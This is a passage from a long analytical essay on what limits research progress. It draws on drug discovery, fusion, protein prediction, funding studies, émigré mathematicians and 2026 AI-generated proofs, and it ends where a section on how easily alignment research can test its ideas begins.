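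The argument continued after the exchange in *Nature*. The critics posted a further reply online, and they say they reconstructed the original use of Web of Science. Funk told The Economist that they did it improperly. Outsiders cannot easily check the reconstruction, because the database is closed. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, complain about the closed database and about the three years *Nature* took to publish the critique, during which the original paper influenced American science policy. In late October, Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, still called the dispute "not yet fully resolved".

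*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with evidence on the trend, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its co-authors, and the list includes their own reply to Holst. Many of the other studies apply the same index to overlapping databases, so they may share the same errors.

Studies that measure disruption without using citations are more useful. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others measured how much new cars and mobile phones resemble earlier models. But the first products in any collection have no earlier models to resemble, so they will look disruptive for the same reason that the first patents in a database do.

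The inventory has exceptions, since disruptiveness rose in fetal surgery and, after 2014, in AI research. If grant rules or ageing professors were slowing all of science, they should have slowed these fields too, unless something about young fields outweighs their effect.

Some real decline since 1945 seems likely, but the original figure of 90% is far too high, and the index can't show whether used-up ideas, crowding or institutions caused it.

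### Patient money

The best-known study of funding rules compares two ways of funding similar scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, supports its investigators for years at a time and tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, have short review cycles and fixed deliverables, and are unlikely to be renewed if the project fails.

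In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had similar records. They gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the investigators, then compared how each group's output changed. According to the science blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), the HHMI group included 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995, and the economists followed them until 2006.

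The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in newer directions. In the 2011 journal version, the economists estimated that the investigators published about 39% more papers overall and 97% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The investigators also published about a third more papers that were cited less than the least-cited work of their earlier careers, as one would expect from people who take more risks.

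HHMI chooses people it expects to do well, and its committees may have noticed promise that does not show up in a publication record, which statistical matching cannot correct for. The award also includes money, prestige, time and tolerance of failure, and the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. Not every scientist could get the same gain, because only 1% of papers can be in the top 1%. Some of the investigators' extra top papers must have displaced other people's.

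### The price of a new direction

Funders can also try to steer scientists by offering money for a particular topic. The economist Kyle Myers estimated how well this works using the NIH's calls for research on named subjects. According to *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, published by the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health, he used grant data from 2002 to 2009 and measured how closely the wording of a scientist's earlier papers matched each call. Scientists whose work was far from the topic seldom applied, and Myers calculated how much more money it would have taken to attract them.

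In the abstract of his working paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers writes that a scientist would need four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, to shift subject by one standard deviation, which he calls a "qualitatively small difference." The figures imply a starting grant of about $330,000 a year. With the extra million, a funder could instead pay ten new researchers $100,000 each.

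The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) still finds large switching costs but adds that they may be more than offset by the higher productivity of the scientists who apply for targeted grants. Myers also wrote in an article for the London School of Economics that he knew of no grant meant simply to let a laboratory change its focus, which he found surprising (Myers 2019).

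If established scientists rarely move, a field changes direction mainly when new people enter it. This fits what happened after eminent scientists died, when outsiders rather than their former collaborators brought in the new work. Funders are not necessarily to blame for the cost of moving, because a biologist who changes topic has to learn new methods and read a new literature. Part of the $1 million may therefore reflect the burden of knowledge. Myers also measured subjects by the words in abstracts, and two projects can share most of their vocabulary but need quite different skills.

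Randomly assigning scientists to different grant rules would provide stronger evidence than any of these comparisons, but too few such trials have been run to show which reforms work. Matt Faherty, who interviewed 31 people for a 2026 review of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), concluded that "we do not yet know which actually work". According to Curry, the NSF has just set up an Office of Metascience, which could run such trials. Faherty thinks the office will first have to solve the harder problem of how to compare the quality of research results, which nobody can yet do well.

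### How much of the slowdown could this explain?

Bad funding rules can explain falling research productivity only if they got worse. The HHMI study compares two kinds of grant over the same years, so it shows that one may be better, but it doesn't show that funding used to be more patient. The study of dominant scientists' deaths has the same limit, since there were dominant scientists in 1950 too.

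If every American researcher had patient funding in 1960, none has it now, and the change halved what each one produces, that would explain a factor of two in the sixfold fall in output per researcher. Ekerdt and Wu attribute about as much to diluted talent. The true effect of the funding change is probably much smaller, because all three assumptions are extreme.

The same factor of two would leave a ninefold fall in chips and about a 20-fold fall in drugs unexplained, and it probably should not be applied to those industries. The three studies that follow individual scientists closely, on deaths, HHMI and switching costs, cover the life sciences, mostly in universities. Companies fund most research on chips and new drugs, and they do not depend on NIH reviewers.

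Companies have institutional problems too. According to Scannell, some drug-company staff kept quiet about poor disease models to protect their programmes. In fusion, the most important decision was whether governments would pay for the next machine. Nobody has measured either effect in a way that allows comparison with the grant studies.

Institutions could still matter more than these factors suggest, because measures of research productivity leave out ideas that a field never tried. The outsiders who entered after a star's death were presumably just as capable a year earlier, and their papers were unusually good. At least in those subfields, there were enough capable people, but too few were willing to enter.

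## Is pure mathematics limited by ability?

Outsiders can win acceptance more easily in mathematics, where they can offer a proof, than in biology, where challenging an established view means persuading people who may have built their careers on it. In April 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed gap before. The journal accepted the paper the following month.

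Pure mathematics lacks most of the obstacles that slow drug research and fusion. Its researchers need little equipment. A bad idea often fails within days, when someone finds a counterexample or a step that doesn't follow. Anyone with the right training can in principle check a finished proof. Once the proof has been checked, the theorem needs no further validation, such as a clinical trial.

In the earlier example, where each test took nine years, thinking twice as fast shortened the expected wait for a success by only a twentieth. If each test took a month, thinking twice as fast would cut the wait nearly in half, from about 11 years to 6. Ability should therefore matter more in mathematics, where tests are shorter, than in the fields covered so far.

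### From the Olympiad to the Fields Medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which each country enters up to six school pupils, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced the 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 through doctoral records and a database of mathematical papers.

The table gives the average outcome and the gain that went with each extra point, among contestants from the same country and year:

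| Outcome | Average contestant | Each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point |
| Mathematical papers by 2015 | About 3 | +2.6% |
| Citations of those papers | About 34 | +4.3% |
| Invited to speak at the field's main congress | 1% | +0.1 points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 points |

The average score was 16 out of 42. A contestant who scored ten points more than another was about 50% more likely to earn a doctorate and about twice as likely to speak at the congress. The odds of winning a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, rose even more. Scores on the hardest problems predicted careers better than scores on the easy ones.

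Agarwal and Gaule also found that gold medallists who later took doctorates were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten best mathematics departments. That figure depends on very few people, since about nine of the 4,710 contestants (0.2%) won the medal and only 145 gold medallists had doctorates. The steady rise in papers and citations with each additional point scored is stronger evidence because it is based on thousands of people.

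A contestant's country also made a large difference. Contestants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They also published about 29% fewer papers and received about 43% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule report these gaps as 34% and 56%, which are approximations from a logarithmic scale. If contestants from all poorer countries had matched those from rich ones, the whole group would have published about 10% more papers and received about 17% more citations.

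Medallists from the poorest countries don't seem to have become researchers in other fields instead, because they were no more likely than other medallists to hold academic jobs outside mathematics. The calculation also leaves out everyone who never reached the contest. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 64% of the gold medallists.

The Olympiad study can't separate natural ability from training. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean teenage problem-solving ability, whatever produced it. A high score may itself help a career, by raising a student's confidence or getting them into a better university, but Agarwal and Gaule say they cannot test this directly. Contestants in poorer countries may train harder to reach the same score, or see the contest as a way into university rather than into research. If so, part of the gap between countries would reflect differences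 in ability or interest rather than lost opportunity.

It also follows individuals rather than the field. A gold medallist who wins a post at Princeton may prove theorems that nobody else would have found, or may take the post from someone nearly as good.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

When the Soviet Union collapsed, a group of exceptionally able mathematicians moved abroad almost at once. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran studied what happened to the Americans these émigrés joined. Such a sudden change in talent is a useful test of whether ability limits the field, because it does not depend on how well the field was already doing.

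Soviet mathematics had developed almost separately for 70 years. The authorities opened letters from abroad and restricted foreign publication, so Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for each American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for each American paper on statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans who worked on subjects in which the Soviets specialised with Americans who worked on other subjects.

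About 1,050 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States, which had about 29,400 active mathematicians. Between 1992 and 2008, the average émigré in the United States published 27 papers, compared with seven for the average American, and received about five times as many citations. The émigrés also brought new ideas. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a problem had stumped him for 20 years and that he had asked everyone in America who might be able to solve it. He said Soviet scientists had already done a great deal of work on such problems.

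Yet Americans in the overlapping subjects did worse. The economists estimate that someone whose earlier work perfectly matched the Soviet pattern published 2.2 fewer papers over the next 17 years than someone whose work was unrelated to it. The quarter whose work overlapped most also wrote about a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the top tenth by citations. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this loss but did not gain.

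At universities that hired an émigré, early-career mathematicians were about 10 percentage points more likely to leave, while their older colleagues were unaffected. Many who left moved to much weaker departments, and others stopped publishing.

To estimate the effect on total output, Borjas and Doran used each American's record before 1992 to predict how many papers they would publish as they aged:

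| Papers per year, 1992–1999 | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans most exposed to Soviet competition (a quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 | −1,047 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +87 |
| Least exposed quarter | 901 | 1,253 | +353 |
| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | −607 |
| Americans and émigrés together | 9,482 | 9,245 | −236 |

The émigrés published 371 papers a year and the Americans published 607 fewer than predicted, so the total did not rise. The prediction is rough, because it was off by 39% for the least exposed group's output.

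Borjas and Doran think that a fixed number of posts explains much of this. The number of full-time staff with doctorates in departments that train doctoral students rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 between 1990 and 1994, and it fell in the best-ranked departments. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help the newcomers, and all refused. Journal space was also limited. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, those who competed with the Soviets lost more output in countries where more émigrés had arrived, and in countries where mathematicians relied more on journals shared with other countries. Both patterns fit the explanation, though ten countries is a small sample.

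The evidence of displacement is clear for the first eight years but uncertain over a longer period. For 1992 to 2008, the economists estimate that the émigrés and Americans together published 284 more papers a year than they would have without the influx, with a standard error of about 167. The émigrés themselves published about 432 a year. The estimate is therefore compatible with no gain at all, and also with the émigrés' papers adding to the total without displacing any American ones.

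Counting papers also makes a gain hard to detect, because if journals print a fixed number of pages, the number of papers cannot rise much however good the mathematicians are. Citations are a slightly better measure, and their combined total was about 4% higher than predicted, but this could be chance. Borjas and Doran see a weak case that American mathematics lost some theorems but gained a somewhat larger number of slightly more interesting ones.

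An inflow of elite talent therefore may not raise a field's output if the number of jobs stays the same. But the newcomers won those jobs because they were better, so the study is poor evidence that ability doesn't affect the theorems people prove. It mainly shows that universities had a limited number of jobs for capable mathematicians.

### Proofs that took years to accept

Checking is another limit. Proofs are generally easy to check, but there are some famous exceptions. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. The proof was about 250 pages long and depended on extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported in 2003 that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all of the calculations. The journal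 published it in 2005.

Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture has fared worse. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. It says, roughly, that the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers is rarely much smaller than c. In 1 + 8 = 9, for example, the primes are 2 and 3, and their product is 6.

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, about 500 pages long, using a theory he had built largely alone. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading number theorists, visited him in Kyoto and concluded that a central step did not work. He replied that they had misunderstood it. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but most specialists outside his circle still do not accept the proof. Both sides are highly able, yet years of discussion have not settled the question.

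Hales decided to remove the doubt by writing a formal proof. A formal proof includes the steps that an ordinary proof leaves for experts to fill in, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Lean is the best-known language for such proofs today. Hales's team used two similar systems and finished in 2014, 16 years after his announcement and about 11 years after he began the formal proof.

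A computer check is excellent evidence that a formal proof proves its formal statement, but someone still has to make sure the statement means what mathematicians think it means. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every odd number divisible by two is prime, because no such numbers exist. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* makes the same general point, that independent mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance.

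### Cheap proofs in 2026

Until recently, few people could find proofs for hard open problems, but AI systems have quickly changed that. FrontierMath Tier 4, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of research-level problems with answers a computer can check. The best system solved about 5% of them in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. But these problems have known answers, so solving them does not add to mathematics.

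The problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős are closer to research, because many are still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The model had found solutions that already existed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In May 2026 an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof had already inspired further work by August, when the company published ten more results. Finding those ten would have cost customers about $2,000 in computing, according to a company statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

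In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hales's team needed 11 years to formalise and verify the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denied this, and how much of the credit belongs to the model is disputed.

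The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the average published result took about three hours of computing on its most expensive ChatGPT service. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns what approximate answers computers can find quickly, and a solution to a 1940s question about operator algebras.

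OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A wrong sign had ruined an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 others. These 17 are about 2% of the total, but that share includes only papers with mistakes found in the first day.

The repository has Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure in late November and reported that mathematicians had found further mistakes that invalidated the conclusions of some papers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain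 errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but as of October the group had not endorsed the findings.

### Has the limit moved?

If the 42% applies to groups of results, about 216 groups have no Lean proof. If each took a specialist a week to check, one person would need more than four years to check them all. Finding all 372 published results took about 1,100 hours of computing, not counting failed attempts, or about 47 days if the sessions ran one after another.

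Two hundred mathematicians could finish the checking in about a week, but only a few people may be able to judge any one result, and they have other work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought only seven were relevant, found only one formally verified, and said acceptance would take time.

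Lean could remove much of the checking if models can formalise their own proofs, and the 17 hours for Navier–Stokes suggest they increasingly can. Lean helps less with understanding the proofs. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noted that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. A proof that nobody understands still settles whether a statement is true, but gives mathematicians little to build on.

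If the famous results hold up, they will be good evidence that progress on those problems was limited by the ability to find proofs. Able people had worked on some of them for decades, with all the equipment and published theorems they needed, and a stronger solver then solved them in hours or days. The many obscure results are weaker evidence. Some of those questions may have been open only because nobody had tried them, and more mathematicians of ordinary ability might have answered them too.

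Choosing the question may matter more now. The mathematician Terence Tao expects large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work, according to an article in *IEEE Spectrum* quoted by Willison (2026). But AI may also choose some of the questions. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suspect that the model posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

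Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. That list would help mathematicians decide what to work on, since it would separate the problems that only needed someone's attention from those that a very strong solver still can't solve.

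## How to tell what limits a field

A stronger solver settled old mathematical problems within days, whereas drug companies gained far better tools and for decades launched hardly any more drugs than before. Research funders would like to know in advance which kind of field they are dealing with, but they can't tell from a falling productivity curve.

### A method from development economics

Economists who advise poor countries face a similar problem with schooling. The average person in the developing world had two years of schooling in 1950 and seven in 2010, but on average the extra schooling did not bring higher incomes. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani compare Ghana with Thailand. Schooling in Ghana came close to France's mid-1990s level, but income per person stagnated. Thailand added less schooling, and its income per person boomed.

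Santos and Hani use growth diagnostics, a method Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco introduced in 2008 to find the one obstacle whose removal would add most to growth. They insist that obstacles must always be compared with one another, so nobody can tell whether a lack of skills is a country's main obstacle without also checking its finance, infrastructure and laws. Similarly, nobody can show that a shortage of able researchers is the main thing limiting a field by studying only the researchers.

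Harvard's Growth Lab, which uses growth diagnostics, expects the binding constraint to be scarce and therefore expensive, and then asks why nobody has removed it. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, adds that if an explanation is right, the other evidence it implies should also turn up.

Hausmann's example, which appears in the World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, is the Sahara. Of the few animals that thrive there, many are camels and hardly any are hippos, which is a good clue that water is scarce. Similarly, drug companies have done well with single-gene diseases, which have good laboratory models, and that suggests good models are scarce for other diseases. But high prices for rare-disease drugs also attract companies, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

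### Five signs

The easiest sign to check is how long a finished idea waits for a meaningful test. Protein researchers submitted predictions about three weeks after seeing a sequence, while tokamak physicists have been waiting since the 1990s to study a plasma that mostly heats itself.

The cost of a test matters as much as its length, because it determines how many tests can run at once. In the earlier example with nine-year tests, starting a new test every year cut the expected wait from 100 years to 19. Slow tests therefore limit a field much more when they are also expensive. However, the Growth Lab's rule that scarce things are expensive fails when the seller can't collect the value. A better disease model, for example, would be worth a great deal to medicine, but it sells for little because rivals can copy the benefit.

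It also helps to know what share of the ideas that pass the proxy test then fail the real one. A high failure rate may mean that the proxy has low predictive validity, or that few of the ideas were good. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a proxy test keeps half of the good ideas and only 1% of the bad ones. About 95% of the ideas that pass will still fail the real test. The cleanest way to separate the two explanations is to run old successes and old failures through the proxy, as Scannell did with drugs whose danger to the liver was already known.

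Experts may also disagree about what success is. Nearly all mathematicians accept a theorem once they have checked its proof, but researchers who study science itself still disagree about whether science has become less disruptive. Where there is no agreed standard, a failed idea can survive for years and researchers learn little from trying it.

Finally, a field may have a queue of untested ideas. If researchers offered a free test can immediately say what they would run, more ideas will not help much. If they can't, the field is probably short of ideas, or of people who can come up with them. The length of the queue is a poor guide by itself, because many of the ideas may be near-copies of each other, like the cancer compounds that companies aimed at the same few targets.

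| | Drugs | Fusion (tokamaks) | Protein structure | Pure mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait for the real test** | Roughly 8 years from first human trial to approval | Nearly 30 years so far for a machine to beat the 1997 record for energy gain | Weeks to months | Days to months, occasionally years |
| **Cost of a test** | Often over $100 million for a full set of trials | Billions of dollars | Almost nothing once someone has measured the protein | Experts' time |
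| **Passes the proxy, fails the real test** | Often: about six in ten fail phase II | Too few machines to say | Rarely for single proteins, more often where a drug binds | Rarely |
| **Agreement on success** | Good | Good | Very good | Nearly complete |
| **Queue of untested ideas** | Long | Long | Short | Short until 2026, now hundreds of AI papers |
| **Likely limit** | Tests that predict results in patients, and the cost of trials | The next machine and the money for it | Sequences and methods, then skill and organisation; now data for RNA and drug binding | Finding proofs; since 2026, perhaps checking and understanding them |
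| **Confidence** | Fairly high that it is testing, low on which part of testing | High for 1997 to 2026, low for the route to a power station | Medium | Fairly high for famous problems if the AI proofs hold up, low for the rest |

These verdicts are judgements. The signs mainly show whether testing limits a field. They are much worse at distinguishing between other possible limits, such as talent, data and institutions. Protein researchers had fast, cheap tests, agreed standards and no long queue throughout their ten flat years, so all five signs would have indicated that testing wasn't the limit. But nobody could have used the signs to decide whether to hire better people or wait for more sequences.

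### When one input suddenly changes

Better evidence comes from events that change one input and leave the others roughly unchanged. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed university buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these events to compare the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities.

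When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. If output follows a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall to about the 42nd percentile after losing the scientists and the 48th after losing the facilities. Losing star scientists was especially harmful.

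*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) summarises related work by Waldinger that traced the long decline of departments that lost their best scientists to weaker hiring afterwards. The colleagues who stayed did not become less productive. Good scientists seem to have attracted other good scientists, so these departments had trouble replacing the people they lost.

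This is strong evidence about departments but weaker evidence about fields. A chemist's move from Berlin to New York hurt Berlin but may have done little harm to chemistry. Governments could rebuild a bombed lecture hall, and much of 1930s science needed only modest equipment. Losing TFTR in 1990 would have hurt fusion research far more than losing a building.

*What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) supports that distinction. It found that scientists who lost specialised equipment in laboratory explosions, fires and floods suffered a substantial and lasting fall in output. People mattered more than buildings in wartime Germany, but that doesn't mean they matter more than instruments in a field that depends on instruments.

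Moser and her co-authors studied the effect of the émigrés' arrival in America. German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, and 26 of those dismissed found professional work in the United States. Moser and her co-authors took 166 categories of American chemical patents in which German or Austrian academics had been active, and compared the 60 where émigrés patented with the other 106. They left out the émigrés' own patents, so the comparison covers only American inventors.

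| American patents per category per year | Before the dismissals | After |
|---|---|---|
| Categories with émigrés | 149 | 287 |
| Categories with other German chemists only | 218 | 249 |

After adjusting for factors such as the age of each category, the economists estimate that the émigrés raised American patenting in their fields by 31%. Émigrés might have chosen promising fields after they arrived, so the economists repeated the comparison using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and the estimate rose to 71%. They think the first figure is too low because anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of some of the best American posts.

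The professors probably did not produce the whole increase themselves. Only 13 of them took out American patents, 157 in total. A 31% rise in 60 categories over 38 years comes to about 170,000 extra patents, counting a patent once for each category it falls in, or about a thousand for every émigré patent. The economists suggest that a larger movement of scientists entered the same fields as the professors, and they found 34 younger chemists who also moved to America. When they allow for each category's earlier trend, the result weakens and many of the yearly effects are no longer statistically significant. A positive effect is believable, but its size is much less certain.

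Most of the gain came from newcomers. American inventors already working in the émigrés' fields became slightly less likely to patent, but about 35% more people entered those fields each year than would have otherwise. Three-quarters of the extra entrants had never patented in any of the 166 categories.

The Soviet mathematicians who arrived in the 1990s did not help established Americans either, but they entered a field with a fixed number of posts, and total output did not clearly rise. American chemistry could absorb more people. An inflow of talent seems to help most where jobs and money can grow with it, so when an inflow does not speed progress, the reason may only be that something else was scarce.

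Changes in tools also help show what limits a field. AlphaFold made protein shapes easier to predict but has not yet raised the success rate of drugs, while stronger magnets let a private company start building a small tokamak.

### Why the scarcest input decides

Two inputs are complements if each is of little use without the other. In a field where researchers think of an idea, test it and then start on the next, the number of ideas they finish in a year is

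**progress = 1 ÷ (1/I + 1/T)**

I is the number of ideas they could produce in a year if tests took no time, and T is the number they could test in a year if ideas cost no effort. Here are two invented fields, both with ten ideas a year:

| Change | Field with 2 tests a year | Field with 40 tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 8.00 |
| Twice the ideas | 1.82 (+9%) | 13.33 (+67%) |
| Twice the tests | 2.86 (+71%) | 8.89 (+11%) |

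Doubling the number of ideas increases progress by 9% in the field with few tests and by 67% in the other. Even unlimited ideas would increase progress in the first field by just 20%, because it can run only two tests a year.

Economists call the extra output a business gets from one more worker the marginal return to labour. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says he thinks people should ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much being smarter helps with a given task and over what period. He gives the comparison of an air force, which gains little from extra pilots if it has run out of planes. In the invented fields, the marginal return to better thinking is high when there are 40 tests and low when there are two.

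He lists what could hold intelligence back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and social constraints, and the laws of physics. He gives particle physics as an example of a low return on intelligence. Particle physicists are ingenious and have plenty of theories, but they lack the accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts superintelligence would help them much except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

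For biology he reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, may account for over half of all progress. More talented researchers could, he argues, find such tools at least ten times as fast. He gives three reasons:

- A tiny number of people make these discoveries, and often the same people do it repeatedly, which looks like skill.
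- Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
- The successful projects were often small and neglected, so money was not what they lacked.

These add usefully to the five signs because they bear directly on ability, but they can be explained in other ways. A scientist with one success gets more money and better students, which makes a second success more likely regardless of her skill. CRISPR's use looks obvious now, but nobody has counted the thousands of other bacterial curiosities that turned out to be useless. Amodei also sells AI, so he benefits if people believe the returns to intelligence are high. Even so, the 25-year gap is hard to explain by slow experiments.

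### When able people build the tests

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around these limits over time, for example by developing cell models that replace animal experiments. The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and questions whether anyone can be confident that a given bottleneck is unavoidable, when AI might give a subject many times more thought than humanity ever has.

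The main objection to this procedure is that people invent tests, instruments and funding bodies, and abler people might invent better ones. If so, a field that seems to lack good tests may really lack people able to make them.

Some history supports this. The replicon gave companies their first good way to test hepatitis C drugs. When referees could not finish checking Hales's proof, he had a computer check it. Better drugs would also make testing cheaper, because a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. Amodei notes that trials are slow in large part because they measure drugs that barely work, and that regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines within nine months.

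Other cases point the opposite way. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and confirmed it in 2012, after governments had built a 27-kilometre collider. Throughout that time, the field had some of the most able people in the world, and they knew roughly what kind of machine they needed. ITER's physicists also had a design, but they could not prevent pipes from arriving cracked.

To tell the two kinds of case apart, it helps to ask why the new test wasn't built sooner. If its parts had existed for years, someone with more insight could probably have built it earlier. The mistimed animal tests of stroke drugs, for example, could probably have been corrected sooner. If the test required a component, a budget or a construction site that wasn't yet available, more ability would have saved less time. High-temperature superconductors are a mixed case. Able physicists discovered them, but manufacturers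 took decades to make tape good enough for a fusion magnet.

Sometimes something other than ability or equipment limits a field. Some drug-company staff kept quiet about poor disease models, and cleverer people under the same managers might have kept quiet too. The right question here is the Growth Lab's second one, why nobody has removed the constraint.

The objection is therefore partly correct. When testing limits a field, people who will only propose more ideas probably won't help much, but people who might build a better test could. Their help comes late, though. The replicon took ten years, and companies then still had to develop the drugs.

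### Common mistakes

What limits a field depends on what counts as progress. Fusion physicists mainly need the next machine if the goal is a better plasma, but if the goal is cheap electricity, they may need walls that survive neutrons at least as much. In mathematics, counting papers makes journal space look like the limit, even if better mathematicians are filling the same pages with better theorems. People who choose the measure after seeing the data can make almost any input look like the limit. Similarly, whether chip research had become more or less productive depended on how an idea was defined.

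What limits a field can also change. In 2005, someone who thought a shortage of sequences was limiting protein prediction would probably have been right, but by 2018 that diagnosis would have been wrong. In the invented field with two tests a year, tests and ideas become equally important at ten tests a year, and beyond that the field needs ideas more. A funder who keeps buying tests after that point because of the old diagnosis will be wasting money.

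For the question of raising ability, the most important mistake is treating evidence about average researchers as evidence about exceptional ones. Santos and Hani describe a similar error with schooling. In six of ten developing countries, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. Governments had counted years in class, which were a poor measure of skill. Counting scientists has the same weakness, especially if average talent fell as the field grew. A field that gained little from a tenfold increase in staff may therefore provide little evidence about what ten outstanding people could do.

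Waldinger's finding about stars is more relevant to that question, and it favours ability. But his stars were within the normal range of human ability, and each was one person in a department with ordinary tools. Nobody has data on researchers much abler than that, so estimating their effect requires extrapolation. The gains from greater ability could level off where tests are scarce, or accelerate if such people are unusually good at devising new tests.

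## How well alignment research can test its ideas

Most alignment experiments are software, so the field does well on the two signs that are easiest to check, which are how long researchers wait for a test and how much it costs. A researcher can retrain a small AI model in the morning, measure how its behaviour has changed and try another idea in the afternoon.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, compares the field favourably with biology, physics and neuroscience. Alignment researchers can read every number inside a model, change some of them and run the same model again, whereas neuroscientists have limited access to a living brain. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than experiments on making models more capable. He adds that this could change if the early stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts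 of text, turned out to produce dangerous models. Researchers would then have to repeat that expensive stage many times to learn how to prevent this.

### The test nobody can safely run

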